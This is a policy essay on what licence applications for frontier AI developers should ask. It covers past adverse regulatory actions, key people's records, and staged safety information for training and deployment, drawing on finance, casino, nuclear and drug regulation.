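The 2016 answer is the most instructive for form designers. The applicant correctly answered "yes" but could choose what to describe, so the answer appeared complete. A table with one row for each decision would make omissions easier to spot. Each row would give the authority, the date, the reference number, the stated grounds and the current status, with a copy of the decision attached. The SEC (1996) made a similar change to Form BD when it grouped the disciplinary questions by subject and tailored the pages on which firms gave details.

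The applicant should also have space to argue its case. Anyone who answers yes to Item 49 on the FCC's form must explain the circumstances and why a licence would still be in the public interest. An applicant that has already explained the same facts in an earlier application can refer to that explanation. The same rule would save a frontier developer from rewriting its account for every new model.

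### What a full question would reveal

A full question for frontier developers might read:

> Has any public authority, in any country, ever refused, revoked, suspended, restricted or declined to renew a permission that the applicant, a listed owner or affiliate, or a key person held or sought? Has any of them given up a permission, withdrawn an application, or promised an authority to stop or limit an activity? Could any open proceeding lead to such a result? Answer yes even if a decision is under appeal.

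The "listed" affiliates would be only those the applicant must already name on the form, so Halden AI would not have to report that an airline with the same foreign owner had once failed to get a landing slot. The table compares this wording with the existing questions, replacing the original industry's regulators and licences with those for AI.

| Question | Refusal abroad | Withdrawn application | Halden Cloud's revocation | Shelved model |
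|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Has the applicant had a licence revoked?" | No | No | No | No |
| FCC Form 601, Item 49 | No | No | No | No |
| DEA liability questions | Probably not | No | No | No |
| SEC Form BD, Item 11 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| EU crypto rules | Only if it counts as a director's record | Only if officials assessed a director | Only if it counts as a director's record | No |
| Full question | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

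Halden AI's decision to shelve its model does not belong in this section because no authority had any part in it. A regulator will want to know what Halden AI's staff found, but that is safety information about the model. If the form listed the decision beside refusals and revocations, a developer that cancelled a risky release would appear to have a worse record than one that went ahead. However, if an official had told Halden AI to expect a ban, shelving the model would resemble withdrawing an application, and Halden AI should report it.

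### Equivalents of a revoked AI licence

Hardly any authority has issued AI licences, so for years almost every frontier developer would answer "no" to a question that covers only licences. But governments have stopped or restricted AI services under other laws.

In an early case, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI in March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks while it made changes. Applicants should have to disclose such an order because it stopped a service, even though it involved no licence. It should carry limited weight in a decision about catastrophic risk, since the authority was concerned with privacy and children's access. How quickly the developer complied may be more informative than the original breach.

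Other cases ended without an order. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train its Grok model. X agreed to stop using the data, and the case ended after X made that promise permanent. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on the advice of the privacy regulator there. The full question would require both companies to report these events, but under the SEC's definitions they might not have to report anything, because a promise outside an order would not count.

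A European Commission decision to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under the AI Act is the closest existing equivalent to a revocation, and every application form should ask about it. The Commission can also accept a provider's commitments to reduce a systemic risk and make them binding. The form should ask about these too, since a provider may offer them to avoid a harsher decision. If the Commission rejects a developer's argument that a model poses no systemic risk, the developer should not have to report that as an adverse action, because the decision only determines which rules apply.

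A company's absence from the European market does not always reflect an adverse action by a regulator. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after the Irish regulator said it had not received enough information about privacy. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep a new model out of the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Google's delay belongs on the application form because it followed a regulator's objection to a particular product. Meta's decision, by its own account, was a business choice.

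Export controls create a different problem, because many decisions under them concern the customer rather than the applicant. If the US government refuses to let Halden AI send chips to a data centre abroad, it may have no complaint about Halden AI, but a penalty for shipping the chips without permission does reflect on the company. Being on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to supply, may too. The department added the Chinese developer Zhipu in January 2025, saying that Zhipu's research helped to modernise China's military. The form should cover penalties, listings and any government restriction on a particular model, such as those on Anthropic's models in June 2026, but not routine refusals that concern a buyer or destination.

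Procurement bans need a similar distinction. In early 2025 several governments, including New York State's, banned DeepSeek from official devices. Governments are customers as well as regulators, and they can reject a supplier because of price, quality or preference. A large developer also could not keep track of every school district that blocked its chatbot. The form could therefore cover only formal decisions by national or state governments to exclude a named developer for misconduct, security or unreliability.

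### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The most difficult case so far involves a supply-chain designation, in which a government department declares a supplier a security risk and excludes it from contracts. Anthropic had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, under terms that ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

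On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. His department formalized the designation in early March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public position. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. Neither court made a final decision on whether the designation was lawful.

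If Anthropic had applied for a licence in mid-April, it could have answered no to a question about revoked licences. The SEC's question covers a suspended or revoked authorisation to act as a "federal contractor". Anthropic's answer to that would have been debatable, because a supply-chain designation does not use the government's ordinary procedure for suspending contractors. Under the full question, Anthropic might still have argued that no authority had restricted a "permission". The form should therefore name procurement exclusions and security designations separately.

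Anthropic would then have filled in one row for each statute, giving the government's reasons, its own account and the status of each court case. Without these details, a regulator might think "designated" referred to foreign sabotage or stolen weights rather than a dispute over contract terms.

As a buyer, the government had some reason for concern, because a military that depends on a model may worry about a supplier that can forbid certain uses. But that concern has little bearing on whether Anthropic can secure its weights or test a model properly, which is what a licensing regulator would have to decide. Some regulators might count the refusal in Anthropic's favour, as evidence that it keeps to its own rules under pressure.

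### When one decision spreads to every form

The case also illustrates the main objection to asking about adverse actions. If one authority makes an unfair or political decision, the developer must report it on every later form. A cautious regulator in a second country may refuse the developer because the first did. A third regulator then sees two refusals, and the developer's record looks worse even though nobody has discovered anything new about it.

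In finance, a denial of registration in one state can have consequences far beyond that state. In 2004, one state denied a broker's registration because he was late in reporting a customer complaint. The state's objection may have been fair, but that single denial made him "statutorily disqualified", so his case had to go through a hearing panel and a committee to the National Adjudicatory Council of FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers.

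Sometimes one agency's decision automatically determines another's. According to an FCC notice, applicants for certain wireless licences must certify that no federal agency has barred them, for national-security reasons, from bidding on a contract, joining an auction or receiving a grant. The law prohibits anyone barred in this way from receiving one of these licences. If an AI statute used the same rule, the Defense Department might be able to end a developer's right to train models by excluding it from contracts. The FCC would at least be applying a rule that Congress wrote for it, but an AI regulator would lose the power to judge the applicant for itself.

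The threat of a reportable decision also gives officials leverage. A developer might accept a demand that has no legal basis because having to report a licence refusal on later applications would harm it more than complying. This pressure grows as more regulators ask about past decisions.

Foreign governments can act for reasons that an American regulator would reject. A developer that failed China's filing process because its model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre would have to answer yes to the full question, although the failure would not be evidence that the model is unsafe.

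It makes sense to require applicants to disclose adverse decisions, with the reasons for each and the status of any appeal, but to give those decisions no automatic effect. Leaving them off the form would not protect the developer much, because the regulator would probably read about any prominent dispute in the press and might never hear the developer's side. Asking applicants to report only fair decisions would not work either, since most companies that lose a licence think the decision was unfair.

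ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing Authorisation of CASPs under MiCA* (2025), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, tells national authorities to look more closely at a crypto company if another authority, inside or outside the EU, has fined, warned, blacklisted or begun investigating it. The briefing does not treat such a record as an automatic reason for refusal. The DEA took a similar position in 2026, when a question about past activities on its new form for medical marijuana dispensaries alarmed applicants. According to Cannabis Business Times' *DEA says redflag question on Schedule III application not intended as a categorical barrier*, the agency did not intend a "yes" answer to exclude them.

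A statement of intent gives an applicant little protection if officials treat every disclosed adverse decision as a reason to refuse. An AI statute should bar the regulator from refusing a licence solely because another authority did, and require it to make its own findings about the underlying facts. The form should group decisions by event, so that if one country's refusal is based on another's, it is listed under the original and not as a new offence. If a court finds that the original accusation was false, the applicant should be able to remove the whole group. If the court overturns the decision only on procedural grounds, the applicant should still report the facts and the ruling.

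Even under these rules, closer scrutiny would take time, and a delay of several months could put a frontier developer a whole model generation behind its competitors. Such a delay is probably justified for Halden AI, since two regulators independently had doubts about it. For a developer whose only adverse action arose from a political dispute, the regulator could limit the delay by setting a deadline for its inquiry and deciding the rest of the application in the meantime.

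## Key people, and what past records predict

A new company has no licence refusals or revocations to report. If Halden AI lost its licence over a release and its engineers started Norvik Labs, Norvik could truthfully answer no to every question about its own past, even if Norvik's chief executive had approved that release. Many regulators therefore examine the people who run an applicant as well as the company. None of the three AI filings covers these people's records.

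### Casino and banking questionnaires

Casino regulators ask applicants for the most information. Many American states accept a shared personal-history form, on which applicants list their relatives, past homes and jobs, lawsuits, business interests and every gaming licence they have sought. They must report arrests even if prosecutors dropped the charges. They also disclose their income, assets and debts, and sign a release that lets investigators get records from banks and employers. Directors, officers, larger owners and senior casino staff generally have to complete the form. Regulators ask about finances because organised crime has used respectable people as fronts in the past, and because someone deep in debt is easier to bribe.

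Britain's Senior Managers Regime began with banks in 2016 and reached most other financial firms in 2019. It requires a firm to get the regulator's approval before anyone becomes its chief executive, chair or head of risk, among other posts. The application asks about the candidate's convictions, court judgments, insolvencies, dismissals and regulatory penalties. It also includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the person will be in charge of. If the firm later breaks the rules in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

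The firm must also obtain regulatory references from the candidate's employers over the past six years. A regulated employer must disclose any breach of conduct rules that led to disciplinary action, and must disclose serious misconduct however long ago it happened. If it discovers misconduct after the person has left, it must correct the reference it gave. It cannot sign a settlement that would stop it from disclosing what happened. In 2025 the government proposed to lighten the regime.

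Banking supervisors in the EU assess each member of a bank's management body on experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time. They also assess whether the members collectively know enough to run the bank. This last test would suit frontier developers. A developer's board can reasonably include a lawyer who has never trained a model, but it should also include someone who can judge the quality of a safety report.

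### Do past records predict misconduct?

Much of the evidence comes from American finance, where regulators publish individual records. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) followed about 1.2 million financial advisers registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. FINRA's records cover 23 kinds of event, including personal bankruptcies and unsuccessful complaints. The study counted only six of these as misconduct, including criminal convictions, final regulatory penalties and complaints that the firm paid to settle.

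About 7% of advisers had a misconduct record. In any one year, 0.6% of all advisers had a new incident, and advisers with an earlier incident were about five times as likely as the average adviser to have another. This held even when the study compared colleagues at the same firm in the same county and year. An adviser's risk of another incident fell from 11% in the year after an incident to about 4% in the fifth year, and was still 1.5% in the ninth.

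If incidents occurred at random, about 2% of the advisers who had one would have had another, but 27% did, so bad luck does not explain the pattern. Medical malpractice cases are about as common each year, at roughly 1%, but more than half of American doctors eventually face one. A single malpractice case is therefore much weaker evidence about a doctor than a misconduct record is about an adviser.

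Even a strong predictor misses most offenders if few people have a record. *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2022) found that 2.54% of brokers with a misconduct record had a new incident each year, compared with 0.40% of those without. Among 100,000 brokers, about 7,350 would have a record, and at these rates 187 of them would offend again within a year. The other 92,650 would include 371 offenders. Barring everyone with a record would prevent about a third of the incidents but also exclude more than 7,000 people who would have had no incident that year.

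The evidence is thinner for key-person questions, which concern the people in charge. Egan and colleagues found that advisers' misconduct was about 37% more common at firms where an owner or executive had a record of misconduct. They write "more than twice" in their introduction, but their main estimate does not support that. The study identified each firm's leaders as of 2015, so some of them may not have been in charge when the misconduct happened. It also left out firms that had closed by then.

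Dimmock and Gerken (2012), in *Predicting fraud by investment managers*, studied firms instead of individuals. They estimated each investment firm's risk of fraud from answers it had filed with the SEC, mainly on past violations, conflicts of interest and monitoring. An investor who avoided the riskiest 5% of firms would have avoided 29% of the fraud cases and more than 40% of the losses. A firm in that group was nearly six times as likely to be involved in fraud as the average firm, but 71% of cases came from the other firms. When Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) revisited the model, they again found past violations useful. Fraud by a rogue employee was easier to predict than fraud by a whole firm.

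Research on police officers, whose job is very different, found a similar result. Grunwald and Rappaport's *The Wandering Officer* examined the records of 98,000 full-time officers at almost 500 Florida agencies over thirty years. Among experienced officers who changed jobs, the new employer eventually fired 18.4% of those whose last employer had fired them, compared with 8.7% of those who had never been fired. The figure for officers new to policing was 10.5%. The gap remained when the study compared officers who took jobs within 50 miles and 90 days of each other.

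These officers may have behaved worse, or their new chiefs may have watched them more closely and fired them more readily. Grunwald and Rappaport could not determine the exact reasons for the firings, though the rehired officers also drew more complaints about violations of "moral character". Closer scrutiny could also inflate the figures for financial firms, since an inspector is more likely to find fraud at a firm already under suspicion.

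All of these studies count only detected misconduct. Honda (2025) used FINRA's records to measure how long advisers' misconduct went undetected, and found that detection generally comes late, so some people with clean records have already done something wrong. The studies also can't show what people rejected by every employer would have done if they had returned to work. If those people were the worst risks, records may predict misconduct better than these studies suggest.

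### Do regulators and employers act on the records?

A record that predicts misconduct protects people only if those who read it act on it. Employers of financial advisers are fairly strict at first. Egan and colleagues found that 48% of advisers left their firm in the year after a misconduct incident, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who left found another advisory job within a year, often at firms that already employed more people with records.

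That study treated anyone who disappeared from FINRA's register as having left the industry. In 2022, Honigsberg and colleagues matched FINRA's data with the registers of other financial regulators, including insurance licences from 36 states, and found that a third of the 395,887 people who left FINRA's register over a decade were still registered elsewhere. Of those who kept an insurance licence, 11.9% had a record of serious misconduct, compared with 4.6% of FINRA brokers.

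Former brokers who moved into insurance had new incidents at a rate of 2.64% a year if they had a serious record and 0.24% if they did not. The 2.64% figure may be too low, because few states provide good data on misconduct by insurance agents.

In 2008 FINRA barred a broker whom it accused of sending clients false account statements to hide their losses. Two years later the federal commodities regulator fined him $150,000 and barred him from its market as well. *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) reports that he still held five kinds of Florida insurance licence in July 2022. State insurance regulators share a database of regulatory actions, and FINRA's bars are public, so a lack of information probably doesn't explain cases like this.

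Some police employers have failed to check an officer's record, and others have ignored what they found. Before hiring the officer who later shot twelve-year-old Tamir Rice, Cleveland's police department did not read his file from a previous job, where supervisors had doubted that he could make good decisions under stress. That employer had let him resign, so a question about dismissals might have missed the problem, but a reference like the British one could have revealed it. In Texas, a drug task force checked an officer's background, learned that he had been a discipline problem, and hired him anyway. Courts then convicted most of the people he accused in Tulia, largely on his word, and the governor pardoned them in 2003.

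Investors can overlook disclosures too. In *Mandatory Disclosure and Operational Risk*, Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues recount that an SEC rule adopted in December 2004 required many hedge funds to register and file disclosures by February 2006, and that a court struck the rule down that June. They used the filings to measure operational risk, the danger of losses from things like fraud and conflicts of interest. Patterns of borrowing and ownership suggested that lenders and part-owners of the management firms already knew which funds were risky. But other investors moved their money in response to past returns in much the same way whether a fund's operational risk was high or low. They either lacked the information or thought it unimportant.

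### Does asking deter bad applicants?

None of these studies counts people who saw the form and decided not to apply, so the evidence on deterrence is indirect. In 2018 and 2019 FINRA proposed rules that would make it expensive for firms to employ brokers with bad records. A broker counted as high-risk after one criminal matter, or after two serious events within five years, such as a large fine or settlement. About 4,000 brokers met the definition.

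Honigsberg and colleagues (2025) compared high-risk brokers with others at the same firm in the same county and year. High-risk brokers became more likely to leave FINRA's register after 2018, and almost all of the increase came from those who also held insurance licences. Of those who left, 98% were still licensed to sell insurance. Most former brokers in insurance can sell annuities, which often function as investments. Complaint data from Texas showed that people with a misconduct record remained far more likely than others to have new incidents.

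These brokers' records were public well before 2018, so disclosure alone had not driven them out. They left for a more lenient regulator when their records became costly to their employers. A frontier AI executive with a bad record could similarly join a developer just below the computing threshold or move abroad.

Compulsory disclosure may do more to change the behaviour of people who stay. The legal changes that followed the 2004 hedge-fund rule let Colleen Honigsberg compare funds' conduct under different requirements. Columbia Business School reports her preliminary finding that regulation reduced misreporting because of its disclosure requirements. *The Effects of Mandatory Disclosure Rules on Hedge Fund Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) reports that the rules reduced misreporting by leading funds to change their governance. A developer that must name the person who approves each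 release might likewise have to decide who that person is.

### How far this applies to frontier AI

If ten frontier developers each named twelve key people, and those 120 people behaved like American brokers, about nine would have a misconduct record. Together, those nine would have a new incident every four or five years, and the other 111 would together have one about every two years. A regulator would need decades to learn whether the answers to its questions predicted anything, and the disasters that AI licensing is meant to prevent should be much rarer than complaints about brokers.

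The misconduct in these studies also differs from what an AI regulator fears most. Brokers mislead customers and sell them unsuitable investments, usually for a commission. A frontier developer run by honest, able people with clean records could still release a dangerous model because its tests missed a capability, or because they feared falling behind a rival. The 2018 finding about rogue employees is another reason to doubt that past records would predict such a release, since the whole firm usually makes that decision.

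Past records are more useful for judging whether a regulator can believe what a developer tells it. The regulator will depend heavily on the developer's own test results and incident reports, so it has good reason to ask whether the person signing them has ever falsified results or hidden an accident, in any industry. Past conduct probably also predicts security risks, because someone who has leaked secrets or ignored access rules could do the same with model weights.

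The evidence therefore supports asking a few questions about dishonesty, concealment and security. It gives little support for scoring executives' risk numerically or automatically barring people for old, unrelated offences. Clean answers should reassure the regulator only slightly, and the developer should still undergo every technical check.

### Which people at a developer should answer

Job titles are a poor way to identify key people, because a developer could give the power to approve releases to a "senior adviser" who appears on no list of officers. It would be better to define key people by what they have the power to do, as in this table.

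| Key person | Reason to include them | What to ask about in particular |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Sets the pace and budget, and answers to the regulator | Honesty with boards, auditors and authorities |
| Directors or trustees who can block or order a release | Can overrule the managers | Conflicts of interest, outside control and available time |
| Whoever authorises a large training run or approves a release | Takes the decisions the licence covers | Earlier incidents under their authority, and pay that depends on launch dates |
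| Head of safety | Decides which tests to run and which results to pass on | Technical competence, falsified or suppressed results |
| Head of security | Controls access to the model weights | Past breaches and any duty to a foreign government |

Whoever commits a developer's computers to a run large enough to need a licence should count as a key person. The dozens of engineers who may be able to start a job on those computers should not all count. If a committee approves releases, every voting member should count, since otherwise the developer could avoid naming anyone by making each decision jointly.

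Some key people will work outside the company. If the chair of Halden Holdings can order Halden AI to release a model, the chair belongs on the form. So does a founder who has resigned but whose instructions the directors still follow. British company law calls such a person a shadow director. Most developers would probably list between ten and twenty people.

Each key person should sign a statement of responsibilities like the British one. At Halden AI, the statements might specify that the head of safety can stop a training run without anyone's consent, and that only the chief executive can restart it. If the head of safety later claims that stopping the run was someone else's job, the regulator can produce the signed statement.

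Regulatory references would suit an industry where researchers often move between a few rival companies. A reference could cover falsified test results, serious breaches of security rules and attempts to hide an incident from a board or regulator. It would leave out ordinary judgements of performance, which a former employer might exaggerate to hurt a competitor.

Licensing rules for AI companies would also need a ban like Britain's on agreements to keep quiet. In May 2024 OpenAI said it would stop enforcing exit terms that could have stripped former employees of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Those terms bound only the employees, but a settlement could just as easily require both sides to keep quiet.

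References can be disputed. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and he returned within days. The following March, OpenAI announced that a law firm's review had found his conduct did not require his removal. A reference for him should include the board's statement, the review's finding and his own account. It would be unfair to him to give only the board's statement, but the regulator still needs to see that statement because it relies on applicants to be candid.

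### Privacy and the risk of losing good candidates

A full casino questionnaire would be hard to justify for everyone in the table. A regulator has some reason to know whether the head of security has large debts or relatives whom a foreign government could threaten. It has much less reason to see the tax returns of an outside director who attends six meetings a year. The regulator could ask all key people about dishonesty and security, and ask about money and family only if a person can access the weights or another answer raises a concern. Each person should send their answers straight to the regulator, so that their employer does not learn about a bankruptcy.

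Few people can run safety or security at a frontier developer, and many of them could earn as much in a job that doesn't require a disclosure form. Some would refuse to fill it in on principle, and others because they come from countries that American officials distrust. If even two or three good candidates for head of safety withdrew, the loss might outweigh anything the regulator learned from the form. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, which is a reason to start with a short form and lengthen it only if the answers prove useful. Slow approvals would also discourage candidates. British rules have let a stand-in cover a senior post for up to twelve weeks without approval, and a similar rule would keep a developer from being without a head of safety in the middle of a training run.

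Records can also be unfair to the people in them. Honigsberg and colleagues (2022) found that women made up 22% of the advisers with misconduct records who left financial advice altogether, but only about 10% of those who continued under another regulator. Some women may have chosen to leave, but the figures are also consistent with employers giving men more second chances. In AI, the people most at risk from an unfair record may be those who raise safety concerns. If Halden AI dismissed a researcher for warning its board about a model, she might have to report the dismissal when Norvik Labs later wanted to hire her as head of safety. The law should bar the regulator from counting a dismissal against someone who was fired for reporting a danger.

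## Safety and technical information for training and for deployment

Honest owners and capable managers can still build a dangerous model, so a regulator needs information about the system as well as the people behind it. It is hard to decide when to ask for this information, because there is no model to test before training, and an intruder could already steal the weights once training is finished. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that it is hard to stop dangerous models from spreading once someone has developed or released them.

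Nuclear and drug regulators faced a similar problem with reactors that had not yet been built and medicines that nobody had taken. Both collect information in stages.

### Two safety reports for one reactor

The United States licensed nearly all of its present reactors in two steps, first with a construction permit and then with an operating licence. Under 10 CFR 50.34, the utility filed a preliminary safety analysis report with its application for the permit and a final one with its application for the licence.

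The preliminary report described the site, the main design criteria, any novel features and how the applicant expected the plant to behave in an accident. If a safety feature still needed research, the applicant had to identify it, describe the research and give a schedule for finishing the work before construction ended. The final report contained the completed design, the plant's operating limits and the plans for testing, staffing and emergencies. It also had to show that the research had settled the questions left open in the preliminary report.

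A frontier developer could use the same list of open questions. The developer would be allowed to start without knowing everything, but would have to state what it did not know and how it planned to find out. At the second stage, the regulator could check the results against the list and easily spot any missing answers.

A weakness of staged applications is that the applicant spends most of the money between the two decisions. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, allowed a company to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit, although the commission's own safety advisers had doubts. Unions sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961 because the commission would still have to make a full safety finding before the reactor could operate. Justice William Douglas warned in dissent that once the company had spent millions, the momentum would be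 on its side.

Fermi 1 got its operating licence and suffered a partial meltdown in 1966, after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. The accident is weak evidence for Douglas's point, since a stricter second review might have missed the loose part too. But his warning applies strongly to a developer that has just spent a billion dollars on a training run.

Delaying a question can also be expensive for the applicant, so the first application should cover any question that could stop the whole project. The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, largely because the county and state refused to take part in an evacuation plan.

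Since 1989 utilities have also been able to submit a single application for a combined licence. It must include a much more complete design, the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass, and the results that count as passing. A single application would not work for frontier AI, because a complete description of a training run does not reveal what the model will do. But an AI regulator and a developer could still agree on tests and pass marks before training, when neither knows which results would be convenient.

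Unlike a half-built reactor, which contains no fuel and cannot melt down, a half-trained model may already be capable enough to be worth stealing. A developer's first licence application therefore has to cover dangers during training as well as plans for afterwards.

### Every relevant study, favourable or not

Drug regulators divide the process into more stages. An American company must submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days before it first gives a new drug to people. It usually tests the drug on a few dozen volunteers, then hundreds, then thousands, before applying for approval.

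A drug company applying for approval cannot choose which results to include. American law requires full reports of the company's investigations, and FDA rules also require relevant information from any other source, foreign or domestic. The EU's medicines directive, 2001/83/EC, has required applicants to submit all relevant information "whether favourable or unfavourable to the product", including details of incomplete or abandoned trials.

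In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and journals had published 37 of them. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as negative or doubtful. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

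AI developers, like researchers publishing in journals, have an incentive to report favourable test results and leave out unfavourable ones. A regulator that relies on published results may therefore get an overly favourable picture, even if every published number is correct.

Applicants for US drug approval must also certify that they did not and will not use, in any capacity, anyone debarred by the FDA in connection with the application. Congress added this requirement in 1992, after generic drug companies bribed FDA staff and falsified test data. It works because the FDA publishes a list of debarred people. No such list exists for AI, so an applicant could certify only that no one who worked on its tests had been found by an authority or court to have falsified results. If an AI regulator later started its own list, it could adopt the FDA's certification almost word for word.

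### The training application

Suppose Halden AI wants to train its next model on 50,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, and Halden AI expects to use 40% of that capacity. The planned total is:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations

The run would pass the usual 10^26 threshold on about day 58. Halden AI should submit the whole calculation as well as the total, so the regulator can check the parts separately. If the run is still going at full speed on day 120, it will have used about 2.1 × 10^26 operations, and Halden AI should explain the difference.

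The applicant should state where the machines are and which company runs them. It should also state how many people can read the weights, whether anyone can copy them to outside machines, and how quickly staff would notice. A promise to follow "industry best practice" on security would be almost useless. RAND, a research institute, has studied how regulators enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries. If an AI regulator adopted such a standard, the applicant could name the level it meets and attach an inspector's report.

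The developer also discloses its safety framework, which sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a forecast of the model's abilities. The forecast will often be wrong, but it makes unexpected results during training easy to recognise. The developer can base it partly on smaller models trained in the same way. The *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* from AI:FAR, a Cambridge research programme, refers to work on building evaluations into the process of scaling up training.

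Stopping conditions need the most careful drafting. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, treats conditions for halting development separately from conditions for halting deployment. A developer that commits only to conditions for halting deployment could keep training a model it had already decided was too dangerous to release.

A useful condition for stopping training would name a test, a score, how often staff will run the test and who must act on the result. For example, Halden AI could test the model after each tenth of the planned computation and pause training if the model completed more than half of a fixed set of cyberattacks. If Halden AI promised only to stop "if risks become unacceptable", nobody could check whether it had kept that promise. The application should also state what happens to the saved copies of the model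 after training stops, because they retain everything the model has learned so far.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would require developers to include stopping conditions in their frameworks. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, a developer would also have to halt further development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard was in dispute. That rule would press the developer to resolve the dispute quickly. It could also let an official stop a training run just by raising a doubt, so a licensing law would need a deadline for the regulator's answer.

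Finally, the training application should describe where and how the developer will test the model. The developer cannot report test results without running the model, so permission to train has to include permission to test. A cyber evaluation can itself be dangerous if the test machines are unintentionally connected to the internet. The application should explain how the developer will isolate the machines, who will check the isolation and who can shut the test down.

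### The deployment application

When a developer applies for a deployment licence, the regulator can compare its test results with the plan in its training application. Suppose Halden AI's training application listed twelve tests and its deployment application reports ten. Staff abandoned one of the missing tests because the software kept crashing, and stopped the other when the early results looked bad. Without the earlier list, the regulator might not know that either test existed. Halden AI should report both, with the reason each was stopped and any results.

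"Failed test" can mean a test the model did badly on or a test that did not work, and the form should cover both. It should also collect the number of attempts, the tools the model had and how hard the testers tried to bring out its full ability, because a low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if they made a serious effort to get a high one.

The developer should give evidence that each safeguard works. If Halden AI says that a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons, it should report how often testers got past the filter and how often the filter blocked legitimate research. The developer should also describe the intended users as well as the intended uses, because a model that is safe enough for fifty vetted laboratories may not be safe enough for the public.

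ARI counts internal use as deployment, on the grounds that models can become dangerously capable inside a company before anyone outside has access. This is the better definition for a licence. Otherwise Halden AI could use a finished model in-house without ever filing the deployment application. Under ARI's definition, the training licence would still cover testing, but ordinary work by employees or automated agents would require the deployment application.

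A licence application should cover the release of a model's weights separately from its deployment. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) defines release as making a model's weights and code available, and deployment as running a system that uses them. A developer can withdraw a service it runs, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model further. An applicant that plans to publish weights should therefore report tests on versions that skilled people have tried to make dangerous. The regulator should judge the model without relying on any filter that runs on the developer's machines.

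The second application has much less force if the regulator can only comment on it. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed on this point in their 2026 federal proposals. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a deployment, whereas Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. The power to reverse a deployment matters because some dangers appear only when millions of people use a model.

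### Companies that deploy someone else's model

Most companies that use frontier AI never train a frontier model. Suppose a software company called Tarn sells hospitals an assistant built on Halden AI's model, which Tarn accesses over the internet. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) distinguishes the model from the system built around it and notes that one model can support many systems with different risks.

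Tarn knows its customers, the instructions it gives the model, the records and tools the model can access, and what has gone wrong in its own product. It can also test the whole assistant. Tarn doesn't know how well Halden AI protects the model's weights, which tests Halden AI abandoned, or what happened during training. It may not know when Halden AI changes the model unless the contract requires notice.

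If Halden AI published the weights, Tarn could keep a fixed version and run its own tests on it indefinitely. Tarn would also become responsible for guarding against misuse that Halden AI might otherwise have detected. It still could not reconstruct the training data or the results Halden AI had discarded.

If the form required Tarn to answer questions about the model, Tarn would guess or copy Halden AI's marketing. American drug regulation has a better method. An ingredient supplier can submit its manufacturing details directly to the FDA in a "drug master file", then authorise a customer to refer to that file in its own application. The FDA can read the details without the supplier having to show them to the customer. Tarn could likewise cite Halden AI's licence and the exact version of the model, and answer questions only about its own system. This would also protect Halden AI's trade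 secrets.

New York's law does not cover Tarn because Tarn has not trained a frontier model. Lightly fine-tuning someone else's model would probably not change that.

### Two proposals for staged licences

The campaign group ControlAI proposes licensing companies like Tarn as well as developers. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes a training licence, a compute licence and an application licence. Developers would need a training licence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that Halden AI's run would pass in about six days. They would submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that proved too dangerous. ControlAI's version for countries outside the United States would require these plans to match the commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

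Cloud providers and data centres would need the compute licence if they operated above 10^17 operations a second. That threshold is very low. A hundred of Halden AI's chips would reach it, and at 40% of capacity they would need almost eight years to perform 10^25 operations. The rule would cover many university and company clusters that could not train a licensable model alone, though it might help catch a developer that divided its work among small sites.

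For an application licence, a company would declare the purposes and sectors for which it meant to use a licensed model. Approval would be automatic for a product that closely resembled one already licensed and was not significantly more capable. The declaration would suit Tarn, which can describe its hospital product but does not know how the model was trained.

ControlAI's list does not expressly require a developer to submit test results from the finished model. The proposal would ban developing or deploying systems without a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities. A regulator would presumably want the test results as part of that argument, but Congress would do better to state the requirement explicitly.

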